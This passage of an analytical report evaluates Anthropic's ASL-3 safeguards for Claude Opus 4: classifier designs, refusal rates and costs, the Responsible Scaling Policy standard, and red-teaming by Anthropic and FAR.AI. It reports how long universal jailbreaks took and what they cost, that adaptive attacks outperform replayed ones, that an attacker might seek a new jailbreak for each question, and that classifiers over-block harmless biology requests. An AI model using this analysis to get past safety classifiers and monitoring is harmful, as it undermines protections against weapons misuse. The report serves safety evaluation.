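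An exemption turns off only certain classifier actions. Anthropic still monitors the customer and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse or finds that the customer has gone beyond the agreed purpose. These conditions suit a pharmaceutical company or a large laboratory better than a student, an independent researcher or a small group that has never worked with Anthropic. The people with the least access to expert colleagues may therefore find it hardest to get an exemption.

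Anthropic also sees a security benefit in the exemptions. If the classifiers block few legitimate uses and affected users can apply for an exception, fewer people have a reason to look for a jailbreak. This argument depends on scientists knowing about the exemption process and getting through it reasonably quickly.

### The 2026 system

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper that Sharma mostly wrote, described a successor that took less compute to run. The researchers now thought the first system's overhead and refusal rate had made it less suitable for deployment, although Sharma and colleagues had presented the same two figures a year earlier as evidence that deployment was practical.

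From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it classified requests without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of requests. The researchers compared this with the 0.38% from 2025, which they called a refusal rate, but the original paper defined that figure as an increase over the model's own refusals. The new figure can include requests that the model would have refused anyway, so the comparison understates the improvement.

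On the other hand, the 2025 study counted conversations, while the 2026 paper refers to queries. If each conversation contained ten queries, a rate of 0.05% per query could affect up to 0.5% of conversations.

The paper also compares four systems with one another, which shows the progress more clearly. The exchange classifier in the table judges each answer together with its prompt.

| System | Computing cost, with the last generation as 100 | Production queries refused |
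|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the previous generation, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 0.38% suggests. It refuses slightly more queries than the two designs in between.

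The 0.073% may be the closest public figure for the classifiers on Opus 4 at launch. The last-generation system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet during red-teaming, and the ASL-3 classifiers guarded the same model in the bug bounty before Opus 4's release. But the researchers did not say the two were the same system, and the last-generation version covered all CBRN weapons.

The cost figures are relative to the last-generation classifiers, not to the cost of running Claude. The final system's figure of 3.5 means it costs 3.5% as much as the last generation, or about 29 times less. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the more expensive exchange classifier. If the last generation added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 system did, the final system would add roughly 0.8%.

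Most of the saving comes from checking traffic in two stages. A cheap first stage screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers this second check, the first stage can be fairly inaccurate without blocking many users. In the earlier two-stage system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. The first-stage model cost a third as much per exchange as the second, but it accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it had to read everything.

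The final system replaces that first model with a linear probe, which reuses calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer. In the researchers' illustration using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Almost all the extra computation therefore comes from the second stage, which checked about 5.5% of traffic in the December trial.

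Scientists may benefit less than other users. In the researchers' tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. When the probe passes an exchange to the second stage, that stage can correct some of these errors, but the probe's score counts for 55% of the final decision. The researchers suggested generating more training examples near the boundary between permitted and prohibited content, much as Anthropic proposed for advanced biology in 2025.

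## Were the safeguards adequate?

Anthropic argued that its safeguards met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, but much of the argument depends on how it interpreted that standard. The RSP requires protections to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean it had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make and use CBRN weapons, and then put "significant obstacles" in the way. It set no numerical target because there are no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks to base one on.

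### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon. Getting them would require a universal jailbreak that left most of the model's ability intact. When Anthropic made the ASL-3 commitment, almost anyone could find and use such jailbreaks, and the company considered this by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. It argued that the classifiers would make new jailbreaks hard to find, while the bug bounty, monitoring and retraining would shorten the time that any public ones kept working.

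Anthropic forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. It did not show how it arrived at this figure.

At that rate, someone working on a weapon for twelve weeks would have about 8 to 17 days of access. That is enough to ask dozens of questions, especially for someone who saves them up. If the days with access fell at random, a person who checked every day would wait five to ten days on average for the next one. Interruptions would hinder a novice more when each question depends on the last answer, for example when an experiment fails and they need help working out why.

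How the open days are spread over the year also matters. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days, but it allowed weeks or months for attacks that required new kinds of defence. One such attack could stay open for ten weeks without exceeding the upper forecast for the year, and a novice could get help throughout that time.

Misuse would be harder than these figures suggest, for several reasons. The attacker has to hear about a jailbreak before Anthropic closes it, and offline monitoring might detect repeated use. Anthropic also expected most jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse. It said it would consider countermeasures with substantial drawbacks if effective jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected.

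The assumption about sustained help is harder to defend. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a good plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out alone. It was unsure how likely this was and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. But its uplift trial for Opus 4, in which participants wrote plans within two days, measured this kind of help. Anthropic treated the result as a reason for ASL-3 protections, but its case for those protections mainly concerned longer projects. It said the classifiers also reduce the risk from short exchanges, though it was less sure by how much.

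Anthropic considered other routes unlikely: finding or buying a private jailbreak, exploiting a vetted customer's exemption, stealing the model's weights, or piecing together an answer from harmless-looking questions. A private jailbreak would give lasting help only if the attacker found it well before bounty hunters and other testers did. That reasoning is strongest when attackers and testers are likely to find the same weaknesses. An attacker who found an unusual one could keep using it for longer, unless monitoring caught it.

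### The RSP's own test

The RSP also required Anthropic to demonstrate through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. This test is more specific than "significant obstacles" and stricter, because someone with enough time and skill can overcome a significant obstacle.

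In defending its interpretation, Anthropic rejected two stricter ones, which would have required it to guard against every path to harm or make its safeguards 100% effective. It pointed out that the RSP includes rules for monitoring and rapid repair, which would make little sense if the RSP required defences that never fail. That is a good argument against requiring perfection, but the red-teaming standard is higher than significant obstacles and lower than perfection. Anthropic did not explain why significant obstacles would be enough to meet it.

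Anthropic cited its red-teaming of earlier classifiers and its pre-release tests as evidence. The public challenge suggests that most people would fail to find a universal jailbreak. It is weaker evidence about a skilled person who can spend 50 hours on the task, which was the average for the four successful participants.

Outsiders also cannot check the whole case. The RSP sets seven criteria for the deployment standard, and Anthropic kept the details internal for two of them, the mapping of threats and the protections on partners' platforms.

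### How much a jailbroken model helps

Anthropic's argument is stronger if jailbreaks ruin the model's answers. Its main evidence that they do is the 24-person virus-planning trial. The group with a jailbroken model did not do significantly better than the group with only internet search, and did significantly worse than the group with an unguarded model.

The gap between the unguarded and jailbroken models is the more reliable finding. It is direct evidence that the safeguards substantially reduced the model's help even for people with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group's extra day should have helped it, although the technical problems that led to the extension may have held it back.

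The lack of a significant difference from internet search is much weaker evidence. With eight people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. In the Opus 4 uplift trial, Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points around the average scores. If that was the standard deviation and scores in this trial varied as much, a difference that large would be about 20 points, and the trial would miss a 10-point gain more often than not.

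Anthropic also tested only one jailbreak, a limitation that larger groups would not fix. The trial shows that a jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still be of little use, but not how common such jailbreaks are.

### Objections from outside Anthropic

FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI research organization in Berkeley, reported around the time of the launch that it had found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. The answers it obtained were about chemical weapons, but Anthropic had stated in a footnote to its announcement that the strongest protections covered only biological ones. FAR.AI later said it had missed the footnote. Its test therefore did not defeat the new classifiers, though it showed how little protection there was outside their scope. The CBRN-3 threshold includes chemical weapons, but Anthropic had started with biology because it believed biological weapons made up the vast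 majority of the risk.

FAR.AI later got past the biology safeguards too, in about 40 person-hours, with a method that could extract information in a range of settings. It reported the weakness, and Anthropic patched it. Forty hours of work would deter a casual user, but it is a small part of a weapons project that lasts for months. But people usually send many suspicious requests while they look for a jailbreak, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice them.

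Mowshowitz doubted that universal jailbreaks deserved so much attention. He asked how a model that could not withhold the formula for sarin would withhold the many steps needed for something more dangerous. He understood Anthropic's answer to be that several layers of defence would together make sustained help difficult. He worried that the distinction between a single answer and sustained help was not fully real and that the defences were not very robust, but he thought they would probably work out for now. In his view, ASL-3 was meant to make jailbreaks harder to carry out and easier to detect, and to let Anthropic keep improving its defences, rather than to stop a sufficiently determined attacker.

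The classifiers' limited scope answers part of his objection, since a leaked sarin recipe is poor evidence of how well they protect biological information. However, an attacker who can write jailbreaks does not need one that works on every question and could find a new one for each difficult step. Finding each one would take time and create another opportunity for detection, and a novice would still struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Anthropic's tests measured how hard it is to find a single jailbreak that answers most questions, so they are weaker evidence about an attacker who works through the questions one at a time.

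Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the protection of the model's weights. His criticism also affects the case for the classifiers, because a thief could run the stolen model without them. The version of the RSP that took effect eight days before the launch no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor.

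Greenblatt thought the exception might cover a large share of the technical staff, depending on what counted as access. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that a company could be well protected from organized cybercrime if it was not protected from those employees. He also suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it did not meet the old one, though he acknowledged that there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that would have been too burdensome to keep.

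Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft of the model accounts for little of the risk that amateurs will make CBRN weapons. Greenblatt had some sympathy for this argument but replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread widely. His main concern was a separate threshold, for models that can automate AI research, which had the same security standard. His criticism is therefore stronger as an objection to the standard as a whole than as a reason to think a novice would obtain an unguarded Opus 4.

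Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on the RSP, addressed the same issue in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He described confusion about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some people thought it should stop technically sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard that did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met it. His account supports Greenblatt's view that the change was substantial, but does not settle whether Anthropic ever broke its own rules.

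Karnofsky called the protection against jailbreaks a partial success. He believed Anthropic would not have made its models this robust without something like the RSP, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. But he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement, Anthropic concluded that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying the safeguards were sufficient.

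### Independent tests of later models

By 2026, outside researchers were testing newer Claude models on a larger scale. In July 2026, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared four leading models from different companies. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

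FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. For Grok, an attack that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested cost $58 to develop.

These prices assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI noted that someone with expertise could probably find many more ways past the safeguards, and it held back some attacks. It also noted that people refused by one model can try another. The same problem existed when Anthropic released Opus 4. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to have reached the ASL-3 threshold and had much worse protections. Strong safeguards on Opus 4 could stop people from misusing it, but would prevent less harm if a similar model was easier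 to exploit.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories of harm, using four families of automated attacks. An apparent success counted only if a majority of three other models agreed. Both Claude models resisted most attacks and blocked nearly all of those that disguised requests in fixed ways. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. This suggests that replaying known jailbreaks, as Anthropic did in some of its tests for Opus 4, can make a system look safer than it is against an attacker who keeps adjusting. But the study covered far more than CBRN weapons, so its overall success rates don't measure how well the biology classifiers work.

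Neither test is good evidence of how well the original Opus 4 safeguards worked. Anthropic had over a year to improve them, and it launched Fable 5 with unusually strict biology classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, these classifiers blocked a wide range of requests, including some that were almost certainly harmless. Attacks are easier to stop when a system also blocks more legitimate biology requests.

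### What Anthropic found in later red-teaming

The closest published evidence about the May 2025 safeguards comes from Anthropic. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported new red-teaming of the previous generation of classifiers and three newer designs. Testers tried to get the models to answer eight CBRN questions, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

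| System | Model it guarded | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty program |
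| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

The last-generation system may not be exactly the one Anthropic deployed with Opus 4. If the deployed system was about as robust, a skilled attacker could get past it with less than a week of full-time work. That would still take much more work than copying a jailbreak from the internet, but it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that a capable attacker was highly unlikely to succeed.

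The lower average does not prove the system had become easier to break, because the 27 hours are the testers' own estimates and the questions differed from those in the 2025 public challenge. The results support one part of Anthropic's argument, since paid testers found these weaknesses and reported them to the company.

The newer systems did better, but the comparison is based on a small number of vulnerabilities. At the last-generation rate, testers would have found three or four in the final system with the same number of queries, but they found one. If vulnerabilities turned up at random, a system that was no better would produce a result at least this good about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series, which makes the comparison less exact.

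A bounty program can also miss attacks. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The researchers also measured how much ability Opus 4 lost under two attacks, using the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The model normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly, but this fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give about 25%. The first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with nearly half.

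This variation makes the earlier trial, in which a single jailbreak removed most of the model's usefulness, less reassuring. The researchers thought attackers could probably develop new methods that get past the classifiers while preserving more of the model's ability.
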